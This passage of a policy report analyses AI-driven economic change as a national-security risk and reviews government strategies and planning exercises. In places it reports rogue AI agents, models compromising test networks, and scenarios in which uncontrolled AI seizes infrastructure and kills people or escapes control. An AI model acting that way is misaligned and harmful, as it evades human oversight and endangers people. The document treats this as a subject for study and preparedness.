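AI makes recovery ten times faster if companies keep all their technicians. If they use AI to replace nine in ten, recovery from an ordinary fault takes as long as before, and recovery from a fault that also disables the AI takes more than five working weeks. Competition pushes companies towards the smaller staff, as it did with the automated ports.

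Repair tools have already failed along with the system they were meant to fix. In October 2021, a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet. The same fault disabled many of the internal tools engineers would have used to find the problem, so the company had to send people to the data centres. The outage lasted about six hours.

AI would still help with many failures. It can search through records far faster than people can, as Hugging Face's security team found when it reconstructed July's attack in hours. It would help less with a failure like Enercon's, where people had to travel to wind farms with new modems, at least until robots can do that work.

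Automation will probably shorten recovery from common faults and lengthen recovery from the rare ones that disable the AI as well. Electricity companies have long prepared for a similar problem, since most power stations need electricity to start. They keep some "black start" stations that can start without the grid and then help restart the others. A port could similarly keep a small repair team whose tools run on its own computers.

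## What governments' security assessments say

Governments' threat assessments and security strategies influence what officials buy, practise and protect. These documents usually treat AI as a weapon that enemies could use, a target that enemies could steal or sabotage, or a source of advantage for the country that gets ahead. None of the main American documents of 2026 analyses a fast economic transition as a danger in itself, and Chinese officials come closest to doing so.

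### A threat assessment that looks one year ahead

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) released its latest *Annual Threat Assessment* on 18 March. The assessment focuses on the coming year and begins with drugs, migration and terrorism. The first section devoted to AI is on page 12, in a short chapter that also covers quantum computing.

The agencies treat AI mainly as a technology in which countries compete to lead. They write that leadership gives the United States a first-mover advantage, and that China, the most capable competitor, wants to take the lead by 2030. They also discuss its military uses. Armies have already used AI to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and it could help them design weapons, run cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. The agencies want engineers to reduce the risks of autonomous systems before anyone deploys them widely. They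 consider human control essential but do not explain how people might lose it.

The agencies expect AI to have a growing effect on every industry and see other countries' progress as a challenge to American competitiveness. In the AI section, they give no growth rate and do not mention mass job losses or regulators who cannot keep up. They warn there that only a few regions can make advanced chips but do not mention data centres, although Iran had struck Amazon data centres 13 days before the agencies stopped collecting information for the assessment.

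The one-year horizon explains some of these gaps, but the agencies look further ahead when they think a threat deserves it. For example, they project that the number of missiles threatening the American homeland will rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The agencies could have described what a rapid transition would look like and which early signs to watch for, even though jobs done by AI are harder to count than missiles.

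The agencies' analysis of space comes much closer to describing structural risk. They expect larger and more resilient American satellite constellations to create a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe. Those rivals will probably respond with new weapons and more aggressive plans. The agencies also think Chinese officials fear that the Golden Dome missile shield would make the United States more willing to use force in a crisis.

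The agencies warn that ransomware gangs are shifting to faster and more frequent attacks. They expect that if the United States fought China over Taiwan, Chinese cyberattacks would cause "significant but recoverable" disruption to American transport. That judgement may already be out of date, because the agencies made it in March, before any AI model had taken over either of the British test networks described earlier.

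Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, went slightly further when she presented the assessment to the Senate, warning that "AI adoption at scale across the spectrum of usage poses serious risks" (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). In the prepared text, published in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), the same warning followed a remark, omitted from the speech, about China overtaking the United States. Both versions separate the danger of widespread AI use from the question of which country leads. But the examples that follow are weapons design and targeting, so Gabbard did not develop the point about the wider economy.

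The assessment also omits disinformation, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). This omission matters if James Fearon is right that subversion is a more likely danger than conquest.

### Ordinary growth in the national strategies

The threat assessment follows the priorities of the White House's November 2025 *National Security Strategy*. That strategy calls for American technology and standards to lead the world, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It also lists AI among the fields that will decide future military power.

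The strategy says American output could grow from $30 trillion in 2025 to $40 trillion in the 2030s. Reaching $40 trillion in 2035 would take growth of 2.9% a year, and reaching it as early as 2030 would take 5.9%. At 30% a year, which economists call explosive growth, it would take about 13 months.

The assessments call for winning the race for AI but expect the winner's economy to grow at a fairly normal pace. That expectation may well be right, but their plans for factories, alliances and military budgets depend on it, and they do not discuss what would happen if it were wrong.

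The Pentagon's *National Defense Strategy* of January 2026 has four priorities: defending the homeland, deterring China, getting allies to pay more and expanding the arms industry. AI appears briefly, as a technology that could help with the last of these.

### The June order on software flaws

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cyber security. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives officials 30 or 60 days for each of its main tasks:

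- By 2 July, the Treasury and the security agencies had to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. It would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and decide which patches should go out first.
- By the same date, the cyber security agency CISA had to make defensive tools easier to get for federal agencies, local governments and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, the tools could include leading AI models.
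- By 1 August, officials had to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Also by 1 August, they had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

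The clearinghouse would help IT departments that have more patches than they can install by identifying which ones matter most. But the order gives small hospitals no extra staff to install patches, and it only directs officials to check whether existing grants could pay for AI tools that find flaws.

Earlier drafts set the early-access period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Thirty days is probably enough to test a model, and to repair the most important systems if the testers work quickly. The British government's AI Security Institute needed two weeks to search a test version of its cloud platform for errors. Patching the systems of thousands of water companies and hospitals would take far longer.

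The order deals almost entirely with AI as a weapon and as a defence against such weapons. A model's status depends only on how well it can carry out cyberattacks, so a model that could do most office work but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme, no matter how many companies depended on it.

The order also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This is a sensible response to criminals, but it does much less about accidents like the breach of Australia's Medicare portal.

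The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The two measures do not formally conflict, because the clause limits only what that section permits and the department acted under its export powers. But a developer might now hesitate to volunteer a model for testing if the results could lead to restrictions on selling it.

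### Memorandum 11

On 5 June, Trump signed a second, broader document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other security bodies to adopt AI faster.

| Instruction | Deadline | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Change buying rules so that agencies can quickly use the most advanced models from several vendors | 3 October | Dependence on one company |
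| Plan high-security computing sites and a range for testing AI | 3 September | Too little secure compute |
| Update the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, then review it every year | 3 September | Rules that fall behind the technology |
| Begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government | 3 October | Too few specialists |
| Form partnerships with willing companies to protect their models and data centres | 3 October | Theft, copying and sabotage |
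| Submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security | 3 October | Unreliable systems |

The computing sites and test range depend on funding from Congress. The memorandum asks only for efforts to "establish" the expert reserve and does not specify its size or how quickly its members should be available. To respond to a failure that spreads within hours, the reserve would need members who already have security clearance and have practised together.

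Using several vendors protects an army if one goes bankrupt, withdraws its product or releases a bad update. The Pentagon had already agreed with eight AI companies in May to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). But eight vendors offer much less protection if several of them run their models in the same building. The memorandum requires a variety of suppliers but does not require them to use separate data centres or power supplies.

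It also tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on. The unexplained speed limit on Ukraine's Starshield drones is a good argument for this rule.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, the order to Anthropic put foreign companies in the position he wanted American forces to avoid. An allied defence ministry that read both documents could reasonably conclude that it needs the same guarantee and that an American supplier cannot provide it.

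The guarantee also slows the response to a dangerous fault, because the developer must get government approval before changing or suspending the system. However, requiring approval might have stopped an update like CrowdStrike's. A reasonable compromise would be to let the developer pause a faulty system immediately in agreed emergencies, but require approval for new features.

Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) advises suppliers to watch how officials turn those policies into contract terms. The termination requirement lets the government punish a supplier that threatens to cut off its forces, but it could also discourage suppliers from objecting to uses they think are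 unsafe.

The memorandum mostly leaves out the civilian economy. It asks the intelligence agencies to collect more information about foreign AI that threatens American economic security, but it does not ask anyone to study how much American banks, ports and hospitals depend on AI. The armed forces rely on those services too. For example, a brigade needs a working port to ship its tanks, even if it has eight AI suppliers.

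### Whether Memorandum 11 removes safeguards

The memorandum replaces National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024, and its "associated guidance". That guidance listed prohibited uses of AI, including removing people from decisions critical to a president's choice to use nuclear weapons.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, argues that the new memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren was pressing for an inquiry into whether the administration was moving too fast without adequate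 safeguards.

The critics have a good argument. The text forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but much of this only repeats existing law. The published version has no list of banned military uses. It also makes the same commanders and agency heads responsible for adopting AI quickly and for using it properly, and a commander under pressure to show results may find speed easier to measure than proper use.

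The administration's defenders can point to other parts of the memorandum, which requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. Controllability, for instance, means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum also orders a new policy on governing AI within 90 days, which should match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco welcomes the updated military policies and the effort to hire technical experts. The White House argues that the Biden memorandum burdened agencies and left them dependent on single vendors, but gives no example.

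Trump replaced specific restrictions with general duties and orders to write new rules. How much protection was lost depends on what officials write, particularly in the weapons directive and a classified annex that was due by 3 September. Crowell & Moring warn that the directive could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* also looks to Congress for the next steps. A later president would find a law harder to withdraw than a memorandum.

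Another weakness of a secret rule, even a strict one, is that it cannot reassure Chinese officers, though it can restrain American ones. If Chinese planners do not know whether the United States lets software fire without approval, they may assume that it does and allow themselves less time to decide.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, which he called the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate federal work on AI. Its leader is Jay Clayton, who had by then become director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, and is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations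 and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies.

In the announcement, Trump wrote that many people consider AI bigger than the Industrial Revolution. This is the closest any of these American documents comes to describing an economic transition. Trump gave it as a reason to lead the world and did not discuss how such a change might affect national security.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to report, which gives it until mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's council of science advisers to assess three areas: cyber security and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and the control and accountability of AI models. The advisers could examine dependence on AI under the first area and loss of control under the third.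 The list doesn't include growth or employment, so the task force will consider a rapid economic transition only if one of its members raises it.

### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Britain's *National Security Strategy 2025* pays more attention to fragility. The government warns that hostile states are preparing ways to disrupt the country's energy and supply chains, and that Britain must prepare for a direct threat to its territory. It promises to spend 5% of national output on security by 2035, including 1.5% on resilience and other wider needs. The strategy presents AI mainly as an opportunity, one of several technologies in which the government wants Britain to have its own capabilities so that it depends less on others.

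The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, put loss of control first in a statement on 30 November 2026. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports his warning that AI may soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He wants countries to agree that people must always keep control. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

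Disclosure may be the most useful part of a compact, because governments could check whether a company had complied. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened. Requiring notice within, say, three days of discovery would have cut the weeks between discovery and notification, though it would not have made OpenAI find the breach sooner.

Human oversight is much harder to define. An officer who has one minute to approve each target is formally in control, and so is a manager who reads a summary of 10,000 decisions the next morning. A meaningful compact would have to specify how long a person needs to decide, what they must be able to see, and whether the system can be stopped in time.

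Critics can also object that the countries most worried about falling behind have the least reason to sign. The compact would need both the United States and China, which control most leading AI, and each would want proof that the other was complying. There is a modest precedent in the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and President Xi that people, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Limits on AI research would require far more of both countries than that agreement, which included no inspections and didn't require either to give up anything it was known to want.

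Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting may avoid rules that conflict with other countries'. But Britain could require companies at home to report incidents without waiting for the G20, which would give it a tested policy to propose.

### China's plan for an intelligent economy

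China is the only one of these governments with an official timetable for something like an AI-driven economic transition. China's cabinet, the State Council, published the "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The plan's targets are for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption in important parts of the economy and society by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for China to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035.

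The plan treats rapid adoption as a goal, but it also directs officials to assess the risks that AI poses to employment and to steer innovation towards uses that create jobs. It does not address what would happen if AI agents failed together once adoption had reached 90%, though a country that reached that target in five years would have little time to make sure people could still do the work manually.

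The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), from a Chinese standards committee, comes closer to treating the transition itself as a risk. It warns that AI could greatly change the tools and relations of production, rebuild whole industries and alter people's views of work, education and having children, and it lists the resulting strain on the social order as a safety risk. Unlike the main American documents, it covers economic upheaval alongside cyberattacks and faulty models. The committee's 2025 revision gives more attention to loss of control. These warnings are short, and the framework does not estimate how fast the changes might come.

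In the Chinese government's 2025 white paper on national security, economic security is the foundation of national security, but political security, which includes Communist Party rule, is its fundamental task. These priorities give the government a strong reason to study how mass unemployment could lead to unrest, but also a reason to hide bad news. Engineers may hesitate to publish an account of an AI failure if officials might see it as a threat to social order, and other companies could not then learn from it.

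Foreign readers may also misread the word "control". Chinese leaders, like Burnham, say AI should always remain under human control, but in Chinese practice control also covers the political content models may produce. The two governments could therefore sign the same sentence about human control while wanting different things from it.

### NATO and the European Union

NATO treats AI mainly as a weapon that its members need and their enemies will also have. Its revised AI strategy of July 2024 keeps six principles for responsible use. One of them, governability, requires that people be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. This resembles the American requirement for controllability, but neither document sets a time limit, even though a shutdown that takes an hour would do little against a fault that causes its damage in 20 minutes.

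The alliance has stronger commitments on fragility. At The Hague in June 2025, members agreed to spend 5% of output on defence and security by 2035, with up to 1.5% for needs that include protecting infrastructure, defending networks and preparing civilians. Targets set as shares of output rise automatically with the economy. But if two allies started with equal spending and both met the target, one growing at 20% a year would be spending twice as much after five years as one growing at 4%. The alliance could then divide over who could afford the newest systems.

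NATO's 2022 *Strategic Concept* says a serious cyberattack or a hostile act in space could trigger the alliance's promise of collective defence. That promise may deter a state from attacking a satellite network that several members depend on, but it does not help with accidental failures.

The European Union puts more emphasis on dependence than any of the other governments. The *European Economic Security Strategy* (2023) lists four risks:

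- supply chains that break
- attacks on critical infrastructure
- technology that leaks to rivals
- other countries using economic dependence as a weapon.

Three of these four describe the chokepoints an AI-driven economy would rely on. The Commission later named AI and advanced chips among the technologies that most needed study. Its 2025 preparedness strategy encourages households to keep enough supplies for 72 hours. Those supplies would last through most of the software failures described earlier, but not the loss of a data centre in a war.

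The EU's AI Act also sets binding rules on loss of control. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. A 2025 code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists four such risks: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The list omits economic dependence on a single model, although the EU's economic strategy warns about dependence. The Act also exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, so the strictest of these regimes does not cover the systems most likely to be involved in a crisis between states.

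### Three views of the main danger

The governments differ mostly in what they fear first.

| Main fear | Clearest example | Preferred response | What the response can make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling behind | Memorandum 11 | Adopt AI faster | Dependence, and accidents with poorly tested systems |
| Losing control | Burnham's statement | Common limits and outside checks | Delay for countries that comply, while others continue |
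| Dependence and fragility | The EU's economic strategy | Home suppliers, spare capacity and manual backups | Higher costs and slower adoption |

The case for worrying about falling behind is that a lead in AI may grow, and that a state cannot rely on a stronger rival's good intentions. An army without good AI might lose a war before its safety rules mattered. The threat assessment's evidence on China supports the view that the race is close, but it does not show that a delay of a few months would be decisive. The earlier example of adopting AI eight months late suggests that it would not be. For most civilian uses, a government can therefore spend several months testing AI before adopting it. Cyber defence is the main exception, because models can go from always failing on a hard network to always succeeding within a few months.

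OpenAI's reports of rogue agents give those who fear losing control of AI better evidence than they had a year ago. If AI research speeds up further, developers will have less time to find and correct such behaviour. So far, people have found each of these faults and the known harm has been small, but this is a weak reason for confidence because some of the faults took months to discover.

The harm from dependence is less dramatic but has the longest record, from CrowdStrike to the Gulf strikes. Critics of the European approach object that spare capacity is expensive and that home suppliers may be worse than foreign ones. The automated port shows when the expense is justified. Suppose a trained crew costs the port $3 million a year and can keep it open for the first ten days of a long outage. At $2 million of business a day, the crew saves $20 million per outage. If such an outage happens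 once in ten years, the crew is worth $2 million a year to the port, which is less than it costs, so the managers let it go. If each closed day also costs the port's customers $2 million, the crew is worth $4 million a year to the port and its customers combined, and a government would be right to require or fund it.

Calculations like this belong in national security assessments because no single company has a reason to make them. They are hard to fit into existing assessments because intelligence agencies concentrate on foreign threats, cyber agencies on attackers, and defence ministries on their own equipment. A domestic change made by willing customers and lawful companies can therefore fall outside every official's job. Burnham's Cabinet committee and Clayton's task force could make these calculations, since both bring several departments together.

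Most of these documents also change slowly. The *Annual Threat Assessment* comes out once a year, and Memorandum 11 requires a yearly review of the rules on autonomous weapons. The length of cyber task that AI models can complete grows almost sixfold in a year, at the pace the AI Security Institute estimated in February. Officials could agree beforehand on events that would trigger an early review, such as a model solving the hardest official test or a single AI provider becoming essential to most of a country's hospitals.

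## How planners study a transition that has not happened

To choose such triggers, officials need some idea of what an AI-driven transition would look like before it starts. No economy has yet handed most of its work to AI, so they have no experience to draw on and no earlier case against which to check a forecast. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 different days, by contrast, can check whether it rained on about 30 of them.

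Long-lived weapons also make planning harder. A navy has to order submarines before it knows when much more capable AI will arrive, and Columbia-class submarines should serve until late in the century. Pruet and colleagues observe that the debate over when such AI will arrive has largely narrowed to two years or ten. Either is short compared with the time security institutions take to change.

Planners use five main methods, each with its own weakness.

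| Method | What it can show | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expert interviews | What experienced people worry about, and why | The experts know one another and share blind spots |
| Scenarios | Whether a plan works in several different futures | The authors choose the futures, and vivid ones seem likely |
| Tabletop exercises | What officials would lack in a crisis | The designers write the crisis |
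| Forecasts | How soon or how likely a change is | Nobody can score a 20-year forecast in time to use it |
| Warning indicators | That a change has begun | The sign comes too late, or nobody has to act on it |

### What security experts told OpenAI

Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in security, science and economics for the paper OpenAI published in February 2026. They thank 18 people by name, including a former US national security adviser and the director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. None was confident that they could predict the future or that they knew the best course of action.

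Many interviewees saw the ability of armed forces and other institutions to build AI into their work as decisive. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, compared AI to a feast served to someone whose "jaw is wired shut". Another interviewee thought officials already had enough information but did not yet feel that it was true, and would learn more by using the technology.

An AI company earns more if governments adopt AI faster, so it has an interest in this finding. One of the 18 was OpenAI's chief economist, and all of them worked at American institutions. Pruet and colleagues do not report how many people gave each answer, so "many" could mean a third of them or nearly all.

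A larger survey, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), gives this some support. It covered 111 security practitioners between April and July, about 87% of whom had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. These respondents too thought that people and institutions held back military AI more than the technology did. They blamed staff who do not understand AI, badly organised data and slow purchasing.

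The two groups are not fully independent. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, was one of OpenAI's interviewees and co-wrote the foreword to the survey. The survey was sponsored by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. OpenAI and the institute have quite different interests, though, so their agreement about adoption is reasonably good evidence of what American practitioners believe.

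The practitioners disagreed widely about loss of control. Their median estimate of the likelihood that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 15% to 75%. A planner who reported only the median would leave out this disagreement, which is the most important result.

### Five futures for 2030

Planners use scenarios to work out what a government would do if a given future arrived, without estimating how likely that future is. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies took part, and none could be quoted by name.

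Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the futures in *AI National Security Scenarios* from three uncertainties: the speed of progress (five options), the level of human control (high or low), and competition at the frontier (many developers, two, or one). They chose five of the 30 possible combinations.

| Scenario | What AI is like in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, but more reliable and widely used | Misuse by criminals and terrorists |
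| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many computer tasks | Falling behind, or depending on AI too much |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more companies or states control superintelligence | War between them |
| Hyperpower | One company or state controls superintelligence | Tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody controls superintelligence | Human extinction |

Superintelligence appears in three of the five scenarios, but that share is not an estimate of its likelihood. Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately favoured extreme futures because governments neglect them. They think it highly unlikely that anyone could control superintelligence by 2030, but kept two scenarios in which someone does, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

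Participants who discussed AI Stall, the least dramatic scenario, concluded that AI adoption would transform national security even if the models stopped improving. Planners can therefore do much of their work without first knowing whether superintelligence will arrive.

The Hyperpower discussions show how much a workshop's conclusions depend on who takes part. When the single controller was American, participants argued over how much good the technology might do, and named nuclear confrontation as the first risk. When it was Chinese, they identified no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". These responses are good evidence of what people in Ottawa feared, but a workshop in Beijing might well have produced the reverse.

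A workshop may also have little effect on the government that helped to run it. Canada published a new AI strategy in June 2026, 15 months after the workshop. According to the Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* (2026), the strategy emphasizes the economic benefits of AI and does not address security or military matters.

### Jackson's middle futures

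Jackson thinks planners spend too much time on the extremes of abundance and extinction. His four scenarios lie between them. They all assume that AI brings large benefits, but they differ in how much damage, which he compares to fire, comes from accidents, misuse and social disruption.

1. *Significant net benefit*: small, occasional fires that mostly harm whoever started them.
2. *Small net benefit*: larger or more frequent fires that use up most of the gains.
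3. *Small net cost*: wildfires that spread between firms, and perhaps between countries, and cost slightly more than AI brings in.
4. *Significant net cost*: a firestorm that does far more harm than good, though it stops short of a global catastrophe.

He argues that in these futures, the winner of the AI race is whoever accumulates the largest benefit after subtracting the damage, not necessarily whoever gets advanced AI first. He gives the example of a runner-up who starts later but suffers 5% less damage.

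Suppose AI brings each of two countries $100 billion a year. The second country adopts it five years after the first and suffers 5% less damage because it has better backups and limits on what agents may do. If the yearly net benefit is E for the first country and L for the second, with L > E > 0, the second country's total net benefit catches up 5L/(L − E) years after the first country adopts AI.

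| Scenario | Damage to the early adopter, $bn a year | Net result for the early adopter | Net result for the later adopter | When the later adopter overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | +80 | +81 | After 405 years |
| 2 | 90 | +10 | +14.5 | After 16 years |
| 3 | 103 | −3 | +2.2 | Ahead from the start |
| 4 | 150 | −50 | −42.5 | Ahead from the start, but both lose |

The 5% hardly matters when damage is small but matters a great deal when damage nearly cancels the benefit, so Jackson's argument is strongest when accidents are frequent and costly. The known harm from the agent accidents of 2026 was small, which looks more like the low-damage scenario. Jackson accepts this for the incidents seen by the time he wrote.

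The example also leaves out growth. If each country reinvests its gains so that its net benefit rises 20% a year, the early adopter's annual benefit grows by a factor of about 2.5 during its five-year head start. The later adopter's advantage in Scenario 2 is only a factor of 1.45, so it never catches up. A leader who gained a decisive advantage in those five years could end the contest. Jackson's case is strongest if growth is moderate and the technology spreads, as most critics of explosive growth expect.

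The later adopter could do better than I estimated, because it can learn from the leader's mistakes and does not have to repay the hundreds of billions of dollars that leading developers invest. But wildfires cross borders, so in Scenario 3 it might suffer damage from the leader's accidents for five years before it gained anything from AI.

### RAND's crisis exercises

In tabletop exercises, participants work through a scenario and make decisions. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises last two hours and need no preparation. Ten to 16 players usually act as the president's most senior security advisers, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players receive news of a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, discuss what to recommend, and then learn how the crisis has developed. Girven, who works on the project, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, and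 says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading worldwide and seizing factories.

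The players gave incompatible advice depending on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue agent was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They also wanted to switch off only the most dangerous machines, but doubted that the government knew which those were or could reach the companies that ran them.

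The design partly explains the first result, since players who are not told who the culprit is will naturally ask for better ways to find out. But Australia's late discovery of the Medicare breach showed that the problem is real.

Current or former government principals and staff filled 17 of the 50 player places in the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. One run had only one player from government. The results are therefore a better guide to what informed people think officials would need than to how a real cabinet would behave.

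*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise, run six times, in which players respond to a race to build AGI. China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then an American company announces that it has crossed the AGI threshold and asks for government support. Players who expected the first to build AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The exercise could reveal these beliefs but not test which were right.

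In a third scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran this scenario ten times with 119 participants, who gave top priority to biological surveillance and early warning.

Each group asked for tools suited to its own crisis: attribution after a cyberattack, checks on technical claims in a race, and disease surveillance in a pandemic. These requests made sense for the players, but a government that based its budget on them would be letting the scenario writers set its priorities.

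### What to do with dates 18 years apart

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that 63% of the practitioners they asked expected AGI-like systems by 2032, and 80% by 2035. Suppose a planner also has a forecast from a second panel, which was asked when AI would outperform top professionals in every desk job and gave a median answer of 2050.

Part of the gap between the forecasts would come from differences in the questions. Beating top professionals in every desk job is a demanding standard, and an AI system could upset the balance of power long before it could replace the best tax lawyers. The rest would be real disagreement. A good forecasting record could do little to settle it, because forecasters build their records mostly on questions that are answered much sooner.

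A planner can do better by asking whether the two groups' disagreement changes the decision than by averaging their dates. The average would be about 2041, which neither group's typical member expects. If a precaution costs C and would save S in a transition, it is worth buying when the chance of needing it is greater than C/S.

| Precaution | Cost | Saving if needed | Worth buying if the chance exceeds |
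|---|---|---|---|
| Manual backups at ports | $1 billion | $20 billion | 5% |
| Duplicate data centres | $12 billion | $20 billion | 60% |

Suppose one adviser puts the chance of needing either measure within 15 years at 70%, and another puts it at 15%. Both should buy the manual backups, so they don't need to agree on dates first. They disagree only about the data centres, so any further research should focus on that decision. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan. That chance does justify a plan, because a plan is cheap, but it would not justify every expensive measure on their list.

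Lead time matters as much as cost. A programme that takes ten years had to start in 2022 to be ready for 2032, but can wait until 2040 to be ready for 2050. An emergency plan that takes a year can wait until 2031 even if the transition comes in 2032, though there is little reason to delay something so cheap. For slow projects, the best compromise is often to pay early for the design, the land and the permits. If that cuts the remaining work from ten years to six, the government can delay the largest expense by four years without finishing later.

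### Measuring a country's AI capacity

Pruet and colleagues propose two measures that governments could track. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing output from AI models of a given quality. The usual unit of output is the token, a piece of text often a little shorter than a word. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time from a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose until the capacity is running.

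They give no figures for any country, so the following numbers are invented. Country A has 2 million suitable chips, and 70% of them are working and available at any time. Country B has 500,000, and 90% of them are working and available. Every chip runs the same model and produces 1,000 tokens a second.

- Country A: 2,000,000 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 1.4 billion tokens a second
- Country B: 500,000 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 450 million tokens a second

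If an AI agent uses 100 tokens a second, A can run 14 million agents at once and B can run 4.5 million.

When a crisis begins, Country A needs 5 days to issue legal orders, 10 to move commercial customers off the chips, 20 to secure the sites and 5 to install and test the software, for a total of 40 days. Country B has practised and needs only 6. In a 30-day crisis, A therefore produces nothing for its government, while B produces output for 24 days. A's total output overtakes B's only after about 56 days.

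The second measure is more original, because the first alone would make A look about three times stronger. But in an AI-driven economy those chips would already be running ports and hospitals, so a short latency could mean either that a government had prepared well or that it was willing to cut off civilians quickly. Planners would therefore need to record which services stop when mobilisation starts.

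### Warnings that leave time to act

A warning sign is useful only if it comes early enough for planners to respond. Employment in exposed occupations is easy to follow, but it falls after companies have changed how they work. Results on cyber tests can change faster than governments can respond, as the sudden success on AISI's hardest network showed.

Some older signs of a coming military breakthrough may disappear. Such breakthroughs used to require many scientists and large investments, which rivals could watch for. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre while outsiders saw almost nothing.

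Dependence would be easier to measure. A regulator could ask every hospital, port and power company which AI provider it uses, where that provider's computers are, and how long it could operate without them. Repeating the survey every six months could show a shared dependence forming years before it caused a disaster.

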